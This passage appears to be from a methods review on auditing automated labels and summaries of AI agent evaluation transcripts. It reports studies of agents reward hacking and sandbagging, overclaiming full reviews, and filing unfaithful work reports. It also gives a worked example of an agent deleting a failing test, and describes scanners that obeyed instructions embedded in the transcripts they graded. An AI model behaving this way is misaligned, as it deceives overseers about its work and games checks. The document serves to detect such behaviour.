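In the pilot, the impact detector was inconclusive for 12 of gpt-oss-20b's 17 faults and 56 of Nemotron's 155. The human review showed that the detector's rule caused many of these cases. It could not follow a value into a longer expression or recognise one that the model restated in prose. It could also miss a value because of formatting. The detector read "200-142-16" as 200, −142 and −16, so its search for the wrong result 142 found nothing, although the model had reused it.

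Adeniji and colleagues revised the detector and applied it to the same transcripts:

| Model | Faults | Undecided before | Undecided after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gpt-oss-20b | 17 | 12 (71%) | 2 (12%) |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 155 | 56 (36%) | 6 (4%) |

The revision to the detector did not change the models' accuracy or the number of faults. Before it, 12 of 17 cases were undecided, so the share of faults that gpt-oss-20b carried forward could lie anywhere in a range 71 percentage points wide. The revision narrowed that range to 12 points. If an evaluator had revised the detector between two model releases, a reader could have mistaken the difference for a change in the models. Comparing the releases requires running the same version of the detector on both sets of transcripts.

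After the revision, the impact detector agreed with the reviewer in all 19 comparable transcripts on whether the model had recovered from a fault. Agreement on whether the fault mattered to the answer rose from 14 of 18 to all 18. Adeniji and colleagues caution that these figures are an upper bound, because the transcripts used to measure agreement had also guided the revision. Two blind annotators later disagreed with the detector on a few transcripts. The caution does not apply to the verification detector's kappa, because that detector did not change.

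### Two audits of tool-calling evaluations

Tool-calling benchmarks test whether an agent uses the right functions with the right inputs. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four such benchmarks. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official labels. Two of the benchmarks, BFCL v4 and τ²-Bench, rely mainly on fixed rules. The experts disagreed with 40 of 200 labels in BFCL v4 and 11 of 112 in τ²-Bench.

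In one τ²-Bench task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights would cost. The agent made all five expected tool calls and gave the correct total of $708. It failed because the rule required the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without processing the returns. The run passed because the expected database was the same as the starting one. Overall, τ²-Bench failed eight successful runs and passed three unsuccessful ones. Correcting the 11 labels would raise the agent's pass rate by about 4.5 points.

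BFCL compares the final state of a simulated environment with a stored one. In a set of 50 tasks, 20 of the 25 failures were due to a mismatch between the two. In some of these 20, the agent had skipped a required action, but in others the final state differed from the stored one only in punctuation or in a field irrelevant to the task.

The audit used only one agent per benchmark, so the error rates for other agents may differ. It is also unclear how the runs were selected. The paper refers to experts inspecting "flagged" cases, and if suspicious runs were more likely to be flagged, the overall disagreement rate of 18.5% is higher than the true rate across the benchmarks.

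In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) re-analysed AgentProp-Bench, his own benchmark of simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The original rule compared the agent's answer with a stored reference, but the references described the tasks and did not contain the answers. For a reference such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", an answer could pass just by containing "weather". On 100 transcripts labelled by three people, the rule agreed with the human labels no better than chance (kappa −0.01).

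Gurram replaced the old rule with a validator, also a fixed-rule program, that checks which tools ran, with what inputs and effects, and whether their results support the values in the answer. Gemini-2.0-Flash's score on the same 306 transcripts fell from 63.4% to 5.6%, mainly because the model had run no tool in 94% of them. The choice of rule also reversed the result of an experiment in which Gurram changed one input of an agent's first tool call to a wrong value. The error rate rose by 22.0 points under the validator but fell by 3.2 points under the old rule, which could accept an answer about the wrong city because it still contained words from the reference.

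The validator's kappa against the human labels was only 0.53, but the annotators had seen the same uninformative references. When Gurram checked the 18 disagreements against the correct tool results, the results supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none, and two cases were ambiguous. That comparison had a single adjudicator, and Gurram had developed the validator while looking at some of the same data, so it may be less accurate on new transcripts.

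The answer key also needed checking. In 360 of 945 tasks, the stored list of correct tool calls contradicted the request the agent received, for example by naming a different product. Using the stored lists would have lowered the agents' measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%.

### What to store with each label

Adeniji and colleagues propose that every automatic label should come with its evidence and notes on whether the detector's question applied to the run and whether the run was censored. A person who corrects a label should record the correction beside the original, because overwriting the original would make it impossible to calculate the detector's error rate later.

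For the run with 2 × 3, the verification label would be "did not check". The evidence would be that the calculator returned 5, and that the model answered 6 and made no second call. The question of whether the model checked applied, because the model could have repeated the calculation. The run was not censored. From this evidence, a reader could see that the model had corrected the error, which the label alone does not show.

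Gupta and Joshi recommend publishing the checker's version, its extraction settings, and separate rates for wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. Settings matter because, in one audit they cite, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers written in different ways.

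## Checking labels assigned by language models

A word search finds a behaviour only when it is expressed in words the searcher thought of. When agents did worse than expected on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, Dubois and colleagues searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few refusals. When they read the transcripts, they found clear refusals that contained none of these words. They then built a scanner.

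A scanner that uses a language model can recognise a refusal in almost any wording. But it can also misread a transcript in ways that a word search cannot, and a reviewer can't trace its labels to a fixed rule. Checking the labels means looking at how the developers built the scanner and measuring how often it is right on transcripts they did not use to build it.

### How a scanner produces a label

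The developer first decides which messages the scanner will read. By default, Inspect Scout drops system messages but keeps reasoning and tool calls, according to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*. Whether this is suitable depends on the question. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners for faults in benchmarks. One scanner is first instructed to compare the tools promised in the system message with the tools the agent could use. Scout's default would remove the system message that this scanner needs.

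Long transcripts are another reason to select messages. Models tend to miss items in the middle of a long text, and Dubois and colleagues report that scanners often perform poorly on long inputs, for example when counting. They suggest splitting the transcript, keeping only the relevant kinds of message, or stopping at the first match. Each method can lose information. Their own refusal scanner read whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and then do the task. A scanner that stopped at the first refusal would mislabel that run.

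Scanners also need information about what the benchmark was meant to test, which is rarely in the transcript. In CORE-Bench, agents reproduce the results of published research. Its designers deliberately left out Python packages because installing them is part of the task, but scanners looking for faulty tools reported the missing packages as a fault. In CVE-Bench, agents attack web applications with known vulnerabilities, so they are supposed to look for hidden information, but scanners looking for leaked answers flagged almost every run. Evaluators can correct this by adding a description of the task, the intended solution and the score to the scanner's prompt. Mohl and colleagues supplied reference solutions where they could, but some benchmarks don't make them available to a scanner.

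A transcript contains instructions that the scanner may follow by mistake. In their first small trials, Dubois and colleagues saw scanners carry on with the hacking task instead of grading the transcript. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions, Mohl and colleagues saw some scanners mistake their own instructions for part of the exam question. The prompt should therefore mark where the transcript begins and ends and state that the job is to grade it, as Scout's default prompt does.

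Scanners can also refuse to analyse a transcript. Scout records a refusal as an error, and Meridian Labs' *Workflow* explains that an evaluator can retry the failed transcripts or close the scan without them. A reviewer should compare the number of labels with the number of transcripts, because the missing labels are unlikely to be random. Scanners are presumably most likely to refuse transcripts about weapons or hacking.

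The rubric defines each label. The refusal scanner had four labels: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoids the task without saying so, and a critical refusal in which the agent never attempts the task. On numerical scales, models sometimes cluster their scores at a few values, such as the ends. Dubois and colleagues recommend defining every point on the scale, giving examples of what does and doesn't qualify, and trying simpler yes-or-no questions. They also advise adding every later refinement to the rubric, so that human reviewers and the scanner use the same definitions. Otherwise, a difference in standards will look like a scanner error.

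Scanners sometimes report content that the transcript does not contain. Scout numbers the messages and has the scanner cite the numbers, so a reviewer can check the cited message. Requiring citations also reduces false claims, according to Dubois and colleagues. However, the scanner can still cite the right message but misunderstand it.

In Scout's default prompt, the explanation comes before the label, so the model can work through the evidence before choosing a label. If the label came first, the explanation could only justify it. The benefit is probably smaller for models that already reason before they answer. The explanation can also show a reviewer that the scanner misinterpreted the question.

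Finally, software has to extract the label from the scanner's answer, so the parsing problems of fixed rules apply here too. A strict output format helps, and Scout prompts the model again if its answer does not match the format. Some scanners return a result only when they detect something, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Scanners* points out, so a review needs to include transcripts without a result.

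Every step also depends on the model behind the scanner. Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models, by an amount that varies between datasets. Inspect lets evaluators choose a scanning model different from the model under test, but when an evaluation compares several models, any scanning model may be more similar to some of them than to others. Evaluators can check for favouritism by calculating the scanner's error rate separately for each model's transcripts. Mohl and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce many of their transcripts and also to scan them. Their accuracy tables don't separate the transcripts by the model that produced them, so readers can't tell from them whether either scanner favoured its own model.

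### Testing a frozen scanner on new transcripts

Developers improve a scanner by running it, reading its mistakes and changing the prompt. Its accuracy on the transcripts they used for this is weak evidence of its accuracy on others, so they should set some transcripts aside at the start. After their last change, they freeze everything that affects the labels: the model, the choice of messages, the prompt, the rubric and the score at which a transcript counts as flagged. Then they run the scanner on the transcripts they set aside and compare its labels with human ones.

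If the developers change the rubric after seeing these results, a second test on the same held-out transcripts will overstate the scanner's accuracy, because the rubric has now been fitted to them. Suppose the set contains 100 refusals and the scanner finds 80. A developer reads the 20 misses, sees that the agent blamed a broken server in 15 of them, and adds this excuse to the rubric. The scanner now finds 95 of the same 100. In new transcripts, agents will use other excuses too, and the scanner might find only 85 of every 100 refusals.

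Choosing the best of several versions inflates the result even if nobody reads the mistakes. Suppose ten versions of a scanner each find 80% of true cases in the long run, and a developer tests all ten on 50 true cases. Each result has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points. The highest of ten independent results lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the winning version will appear to find about 89%. Versions of one scanner share many of their mistakes, which makes the inflation smaller in practice.

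A new test is also needed when the labelling model changes. Dubois and colleagues point out that different models can respond differently to the same rubric and prompt.

Both of the studies compared below report their results as F1, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is 1 for a perfect scanner and low if either precision or recall is low. It does not count clean transcripts that the scanner correctly leaves unflagged. For the tool in the earlier example, F1 is 0.43 when 50 of the 1,000 transcripts are faulty and 0.84 when 500 are. Two F1 figures are therefore comparable only if faulty transcripts were about equally common in both tests.

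### A refusal scanner with one error in 400 transcripts

Dubois and colleagues tested their refusal scanner on 400 transcripts and report an F1 of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent refused. It is unclear which model achieved this, because the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner model in one sentence and credits the result to Sonnet 4 in the next. It also describes the validation set as 25% of the dataset, although 400 is 32% of the 1,247 transcripts in the database.

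An F1 of 0.998 on 400 transcripts allows only one error. If F1 was calculated in the usual way, with refusals as the true cases, at least 200 of the transcripts must have been refusals, because one error among fewer would have lowered F1 below 0.998. Accuracy on the four detailed labels was 99.0%, or four errors. If both figures come from the same scan, three of those four errors confused one kind of refusal with another.

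A single researcher labelled the validation set, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. That is reasonable when an agent writes "I can't help with that", but less so when it drifts into unrelated work.

While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some models gave up and claimed that the task was unsolvable or that the software environment was broken. They added such cases to the definition of indirect refusal, reran the scanner on the same validation set, and reported that it now distinguished better between kinds of non-compliance. The paper reports the 0.998 figure before describing this change, so the change did not inflate it. But the scanner in the appendix uses the new definition, and the paper gives no accuracy figure for that version on transcripts not used in the revision.

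The new definition may also create errors. If the environment really was broken, an agent that reported this and stopped would count as having refused. Dubois and colleagues list missing tools and broken environments among the things a reviewer should look for, so an evaluator would need to check each agent's claim of such a problem against the tool outputs.

### Four scanners for flaws in benchmarks

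Mohl and colleagues looked for flaws in benchmarks that can make a score misleading:

- Ground truth access: the agent could obtain the answer without doing the task.
- Answer format ambiguity: the task did not specify how to write the answer, so a correct solution could fail.
- Guessing vulnerability: there were so few plausible answers that an agent could pass by guessing.
- Tool failure: a tool or service that the task required did not work.

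Five people graded transcripts on a scale from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a flaw that changed whether the agent passed). A grade of 2 or more counted as a violation. Few of the development transcripts contained clear violations, so the researchers created some by inserting correct solutions into system messages, making tools return server errors, and having a model rewrite tasks without their format instructions. They used these artificial cases only to develop the scanners.

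They then froze the scanners and ran them on five benchmarks. Three of these, KernelBench, CVE-Bench and Tau2-bench, had not been used in development. For SWE-Bench-Verified and CORE-Bench, the test used different tasks from those in the development set. They treated human grades as correct, and adjusted the results below statistically because people had reviewed flagged transcripts more often than unflagged ones. The human graders could see the scanners' output, which may have raised agreement.

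| Flaw | Scanner model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Ground truth access | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Answer format ambiguity | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Answer format ambiguity | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Guessing vulnerability | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
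| Guessing vulnerability | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Tool failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The two scanners for ground truth access have the same F1 but suit different purposes. GPT-5.4 found 70% of the violations but raised many false alarms, which makes it useful to someone who will read every flagged transcript. Sonnet 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the violations. The instructions for this flaw were to flag doubtful cases, assuming a person would check them later.

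Scout's summary of a scan shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which can be high even when most flags are wrong. For GPT-5.4 on tool failure, it would be 0.82, although only 16% of the model's flags were right.

The tool-failure results are also imprecise, because the human graders confirmed only ten violations among the 167 transcripts they reviewed. Sonnet 4.6's F1 of 0.14 has a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.33, which overlaps GPT-5.4's interval of 0.13 to 0.41. The best result, 0.74 on guessing, has an interval of 0.59 to 0.86.

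F1 clearly dropped between the development set and the test set in only one of the eight cases, where Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.78 to 0.54 on guessing. This is weak evidence that reusing transcripts is harmless, because other things changed as well. The test set had different benchmarks and rates of violation, and the people who graded the development set had not seen the scanners' output.

The scanners' labels also varied when the same transcripts were scanned again. Repeated runs of GPT-5.4's scanner for ground truth access on the development set agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.74, whereas a fixed rule would have scored 1. A reviewer should scan a transcript more than once before relying on its label.

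### Why refusals were easier to label

Part of the gap between 0.998 and 0.14 probably comes from a difference in how common true cases were. Refusals seem to have made up at least half of Dubois and colleagues' validation set, while tool failures were rare in Mohl and colleagues' test. The refusal scanner was also developed and validated on the same kind of task, whereas the benchmark scanners were tested on unfamiliar ones.

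The questions also differ in difficulty. An agent refuses in its own messages, so the transcript usually contains the evidence. A benchmark flaw is a mismatch between what happened and what the designers intended, and the transcript seldom shows what they intended. Guessing vulnerability may be the easiest of the four flaws to detect because the benchmark question often shows how many answers are plausible. Failed commands are common in agent transcripts, so a scanner for tool failure has to identify which errors matter.

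The scanners' instructions for tool failure made this harder. They list "permission denied" among the normal responses of a working command line, but also count a single permission error as enough for a grade of 2. The human graders' rubric reserves a 2 for failures that plausibly affect the validity of the evaluation, and has no such single-error rule. Some of the scanners' apparent false alarms may therefore reflect instructions that were stricter than the graders' rubric.

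A scanner can misread a transcript whose format is unfamiliar. In one retail conversation from τ²-Bench, the side labelled "assistant" plays the customer and the side labelled "user" plays the customer-service agent. The "assistant" asks which order contains a tablet, and the "user" replies with an order number and a tracking number. GPT-5.4 gave this exchange a 3 for ground truth access, on the grounds that the user had revealed facts the assistant was supposed to look up. Sonnet 4.6 identified the roles correctly and gave it a 0, because providing the order number is the agent's job. The human grade was also 0.

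GPT-5.4 had cited the right message and reported its contents correctly, so a reviewer who only checked that the cited passage existed would have accepted the label. The development set contained no multi-turn conversations with a user, so the researchers could not have noticed the problem earlier. Stating each participant's role in the prompt might have prevented it. GPT-5.4 had the higher F1 on two of the four flaws and tied on a third, so its labels were not generally worse than the other model's.

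### When the evidence is the agent's own account

Some labels depend on whether the agent describes its own work truthfully. Mohl and colleagues gave agents the correct solution in one part of their development data. The agents rarely revealed in the transcript that they had it, and often worked through the task in good faith, sometimes failing it. When the instructions told an agent to reveal that it knew the answer, the scanners almost always flagged the run. A scanner that flags such runs may still miss an agent that uses a leaked answer without saying so.

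METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had already tested scanners on behaviour an agent might hide. Its dataset, MALT, contains 10,919 transcripts of software and research tasks from 21 models. The two main behaviours are reward hacking, in which a model exploits the task instead of doing it as intended, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, including every one labelled as showing a problem behaviour, and METR measured the scanners only on these. It estimates that 6% of the labels on the remaining transcripts are wrong.

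METR reports its results as AUROC, the probability that a scanner rates a random true case as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best scanners reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean runs, the best scanners caught 80% to 90% of the true cases.

The scanner's precision would be much lower in an evaluation where the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs involve reward hacking, and the scanner catches 85% of them but also flags 5% of the clean runs. It would flag 85 true cases and 495 clean runs, a precision of about 15%. In MALT's reviewed transcripts, where 62% show a problem behaviour, the same scanner's precision would be about 97%. METR therefore considers such scanners useful where people have time to review false alarms, and sees much room for improvement where they do not.

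Access to the model's reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code, but it was essential for detecting sandbagging. METR had found no natural examples of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform. It chose that model partly because Anthropic's interface returned the model's raw reasoning at the time. Another model removed mentions of the instruction from the reasoning, but the scanners could still read passages in which the agent planned its mistakes. Providers now withhold most raw reasoning, so an outside evaluator should not expect an AUROC of 0.91 when detecting sandbagging by a current model. METR also warns that its prompted examples are often obvious and that some sandbagging may be undetectable from transcripts.

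MALT also contains 32 natural examples of agents giving up early. One agent reported that it had tried extensively and kept running into time limits, but it had used only about half of its token budget, and other models and people had completed the task. A scanner that read only the agent's messages could easily have labelled this an honest failure. The scanner's prompt can include the facts needed to test such a claim. For example, Scout lets a developer insert the number of tokens used, the final error and any limit that ended the run.

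*Time to REFLECT* (2026) comes closer to measuring how well models check an agent's account. It concerns research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. The researchers copied stored runs and used a language model to plant one failure in each copy, changing only one step or passage. Two annotators checked that the failure was present in the copy and absent from the original, with a kappa of 0.86. A judge (a model that grades another's work) then scored both versions, and was counted as right only if it gave the original a higher score.

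| Where the failure was | Pairs | Best judge | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

A judge that did well on one kind of failure could do badly on another. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 53.0% of the tool-use pairs but only 19.3% of the reasoning pairs. Judges were especially poor at verifying evidence, the skill a scanner needs to compare an agent's statements with what its tools returned.

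A judge that was right on fewer than 50% of pairs did not necessarily do worse than guessing, because equal scores counted as wrong. Qwen3-32B was right on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, which suggests that it gave both items in nearly every pair the same score. On a coarse scale, one altered step in a long run may be too small to change the score. The low figures show that an overall quality score is a poor way to find a specific failure, but they do not establish how often a judge accepted a false statement as true. A scanner that looks for one named problem might do better. In the same study, judging individual steps or passages worked better than scoring a whole run.

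*BabelJudge* (2026) describes judges that prefer the longer of two runs even when the extra steps add nothing, miss calls to nonexistent tools, or overlook wrong values passed to a tool. A fixed-rule program can catch the nonexistent tools and wrong values with less compute when the log lists the available tools and the correct inputs are known.

*AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that can use tools and act in the agent's environment. Such a judge can open a file that the agent claims to have written, while an ordinary scanner has only the transcript. This works only if the environment is still available or can be restored. If an archived run has no such environment, the scanner has to compare the agent's account with the recorded tool results.

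## Checking summaries of transcripts

Many readers of an evaluation see only a summary of its runs. A summary is harder to check than a label because it contains many statements and does not show what the writer left out.

### Auditing with full programs and with summaries

A reviewer who reads a summary instead of the record may miss important information. Some evidence comes from BenchGuard, a program that uses language models to find defects in benchmarks. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first gave five models only the benchmark's materials, such as the task instructions, reference solution and scoring script. They then repeated the audit with evidence from an agent's attempt at each task. This evidence was the agent's full program for the 102 data-analysis tasks in ScienceAgentBench, but only a summary written by the agent for 50 bioinformatics tasks from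 BIXBench.

The table shows how many known defects each model identified exactly, calculated from the published percentages.

| Auditing model | ScienceAgentBench, materials only (of 12) | ScienceAgentBench, with full program (of 12) | BIXBench, materials only (of 24) | BIXBench, with summary (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
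| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

On ScienceAgentBench, four models found more defects with the full programs than with the summaries, and none found fewer. On BIXBench, two models found more with the summaries and two found fewer. The share of known defects that Claude Opus 4.6 found fell from 54.2% to 33.3%.

This is not a controlled comparison, because nobody tested the models on both the full program and a summary of the same attempt. The benchmarks also differ in who found their defects. BenchGuard itself had found the 12 in ScienceAgentBench, which the benchmark's authors then confirmed, while independent experts found the 24 in BIXBench. Of those 24, 21 concerned incomplete instructions, and an agent's program might not have helped much with them either. Small changes in the table mean little in any case,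 because the counts depend on which model judges the matches. Three models compared the findings from the audit without summaries with the experts' list, and they credited the five auditors together with 20, 19 and 17 of the 24 defects.

### How a model condenses a transcript

In the simplest method, a model reads the whole transcript and writes the summary in a single pass. The prompt can ask for separate fields so that missing evidence stands out. The prompt in *GenMem* (2026), a memory system for agents, has fields for concrete evidence, signs of success, signs of failure and notes on weak evidence. If a run contains only a direct answer, the model must mark it as weakly evidenced and must not describe a procedure. A single pass works only if the transcript fits in the model's context window, and Transluce notes that one transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Even when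 the transcript fits, the model may miss events in the middle.

For longer transcripts, software can cut the text into chunks, have a model summarise each one, and then have it merge the summaries. Splitting the text can obscure what an event means, for example when the agent reads a password in one chunk and uses it in another. The merging step cannot restore anything that a chunk summary left out. If each stage keeps 90% of the important events, 81% remain after two stages and 73% after three.

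*TRUSTMEM* (2026) tested a system that adds to an agent's stored notes chunk by chunk. The paper found omissions in 8.08% of the updates, distorted facts in 0.14% and invented facts in 0.01%. A language model judged the updates, and models often overlook omissions, so the true omission rate may be higher.

Merging several sources seems to cause more errors than summarising one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied three systems that search the web and write reports with citations. It compared sampled sentences from each component with the material that component had received, so inherited errors were not counted against the component. In MS-Agent, the component that summarises one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of its sentences, while the component that writes the report's chapters made mistakes in 61.6%. A weaker model does not explain the gap,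 because the first component ran on GPT-5 nano and the second on the larger GPT-5 mini. In AI-Q, summaries that covered all the documents from a search had mistakes in 62.0% of sentences.

These rates include missing and incomplete citations. About 31% of the errors from AI-Q's main agent in its final reports were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. The method matched human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences, so the rates are approximate. They come from web research and may differ for transcripts, but chunked summaries of a transcript need the same kind of merging.

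An agent reporting on a large collection of runs can search the transcripts and choose which ones to read. Its report may then describe the whole collection even though the agent opened only part of it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of documents or code that fitted in their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its report or did not disclose the gap.

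The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Opening a file therefore did not guarantee that the agent had read the relevant part. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

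The files were not evaluation transcripts, and the researchers designed the five tasks to make thorough review demanding, so an agent summarising runs may do better or worse. An evaluator can check for this problem without relying on the agent's report by comparing the transcripts named in the agent's tool calls with the full list of runs.

### Errors to look for in a summary

A statement in a summary is unsupported if the transcript contradicts it or gives no basis for it. In one example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a summary recorded "Jennifer Powell: $531.00", which differed from the transactions the agent had retrieved, and the agent used the wrong figure in its final sum. Studies of ordinary documents suggest that invented content is more common than distorted content. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*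 (2025), 95% of the factual errors in summaries of book-length texts were content that did not appear in the source. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a single annotator scored 51 outputs on clinical trials, and unsupported claims received the worst score of six categories. The balance may differ for agent transcripts, which contain many similar commands, files and test results that a model can confuse.

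A summary can omit a serious event even if everything in it is true. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where a planted file could run in place of a legitimate code module. The planted code ran in 62 trials, but the agents mentioned the security problem in only 13 of their final reports. In some of those 13, the agents wrongly denied that the code had run, which the researchers could tell from independent records of the file system.

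A summary can also report a real event but link it to the wrong object or time. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that submitted a fix and reported the live service as "deployed and healthy", based on a health check of an older version without the fix. In another case, the agent reported that its fix was included in a set of merged changes, but those changes had been merged over an hour before the fix existed.

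Shortening a text tends to remove its qualifications. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis in medical notes written by clinicians, so people do this as well as models. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examines the summaries that agents write for themselves when software condenses their context. One summary kept a conditional approval that the approver had already withdrawn. Such false permissions appeared in only 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries from two small models.

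Finally, a summary can repeat the agent's claim of success as fact. The agent's last message is often the clearest part of the transcript, so a model summarising the run can easily copy its conclusion, which is often wrong. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports by coding agents against the records of their work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, of which 69% overstated what the agent had achieved.

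Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. A reviewer with little time should therefore check claims of success first. A summary can also stay accurate by attributing claims to the agent, because "the agent reported that the tests passed" is true even if they failed.

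### Checking in two directions

No single check finds all of these errors. The first check starts from the summary:

1. Split the summary into single statements.
2. For each statement, find the passage in the transcript that should support it.
3. Decide whether the passage supports the whole statement, including its object, timing and qualifications.

If a statement is about what happened, the passage should be a tool result or another record of the event. The agent's own message shows only what the agent claimed. Without this rule, a false claim of success would pass the first check, because the agent's last message contains the matching words.

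The second check starts from the transcript. A reviewer who has not seen the summary lists the material events, meaning those that could change the run's label, its score or a reader's conclusion about it. The reviewer then looks for each event in the summary. A reviewer who read the summary first could easily list only the events it contains.

Suppose an agent has to repair a function that converts dates, without changing the tests. The reviewer lists five material events:

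| Material event in the transcript | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| 3 of 20 tests fail at the start | Yes |
| The agent opens a file that contains the reference solution | No |
| The agent edits the function, and 2 of the 3 failing tests now pass | Yes |
| The agent deletes the test that still fails | No |
| The last test run reports no failures | Yes |

The summary contains eight statements: the task was to repair a date function; the agent ran the tests first; three of 20 failed; the agent traced the failures to time zones; it edited the function; two of the three failing tests then passed; the last test run had no failures; and the agent tried the function on two versions of Python. The transcript supports all except the eighth, because the agent used only one version.

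supported statements = 7/8 = 87.5%

material events included = 3/5 = 60%

This summary would probably pass a check of its citations alone, perhaps after an editor removed the sentence about Python. Every remaining statement would then have support, but the summary would still omit two of the five material events (40%). That percentage understates the problem because it counts all five events equally, and either of the missing events could change the run's label from "solved" to "cheated".

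### What an exact quote proves

If a summary includes quotations, a program can search the transcript for the same words. A match proves that the summariser did not invent them. A failed match is weaker evidence that it did, since a difference in spacing or punctuation can also cause a mismatch.

A genuine quote may not support the statement beside it. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a code checker and kept only the output lines that contained the word "Checked". This left one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and the agent reported "All clean". The filter could have hidden errors, and a later check did find a formatting error. A program that only checks that quotes appear in the transcript would have accepted the line as evidence.

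A quote can also be out of date. If someone approves an action at step 1 and withdraws the approval at step 3, the transcript still contains the approval. Taking a passage out of context can change its meaning too. Hirsch and colleagues found this fault in 3.8% of the excerpts from one system and 6.4% from another. To trace a sentence to its sources, they first require the supporting passages to appear word for word in the input, then test separately whether those passages together support the sentence.

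Reviewers can disagree about what quotes show even when the quotes are accurate. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, language models traced 44 failed runs to find out whether the failing action had followed an entry in a summary. A script confirmed every quotation against the logs, but a second round of annotation differed from the first on at least one judgement in 14 of the 44 runs. The two rounds agreed in 40 runs (kappa 0.86) on whether earlier tool results supported the summary entry.

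Matching words is a poor way to find omissions, because a good summary often states a fact in different words. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested this on 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts, in which one summary included a particular fact and the other left it out. Exact matching distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.512, where guessing gives 0.5.

### Automatic checks for unsupported statements

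Yang and colleagues built a checker, FaithDetector, that splits an agent's report into claims and checks each one against the record of the work. They compared it with a simple prompt that asked the same model, GPT-6 Astra, whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Both methods had access to the full report and the preceding transcript. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Flags that were right |
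|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |

This is one of the more relevant results for evaluation records because it concerns real agent work rather than ordinary documents. The comparison doesn't show whether the gain comes from checking claims one at a time or from the list of common errors that FaithDetector also receives. The same researchers wrote that list and labelled the test reports, which may favour their own checker. They also left out claims they couldn't confirm or refute from the records, which a reviewer would have to deal with in practice.

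Some of the checker's false alarms come from strict standards of evidence. One report claimed that an installation command had created a particular file. The human annotators accepted the claim because the file had not existed before and the command had succeeded. FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. A checker's instructions should specify which ordinary inferences it may accept.

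### Automatic checks for omissions

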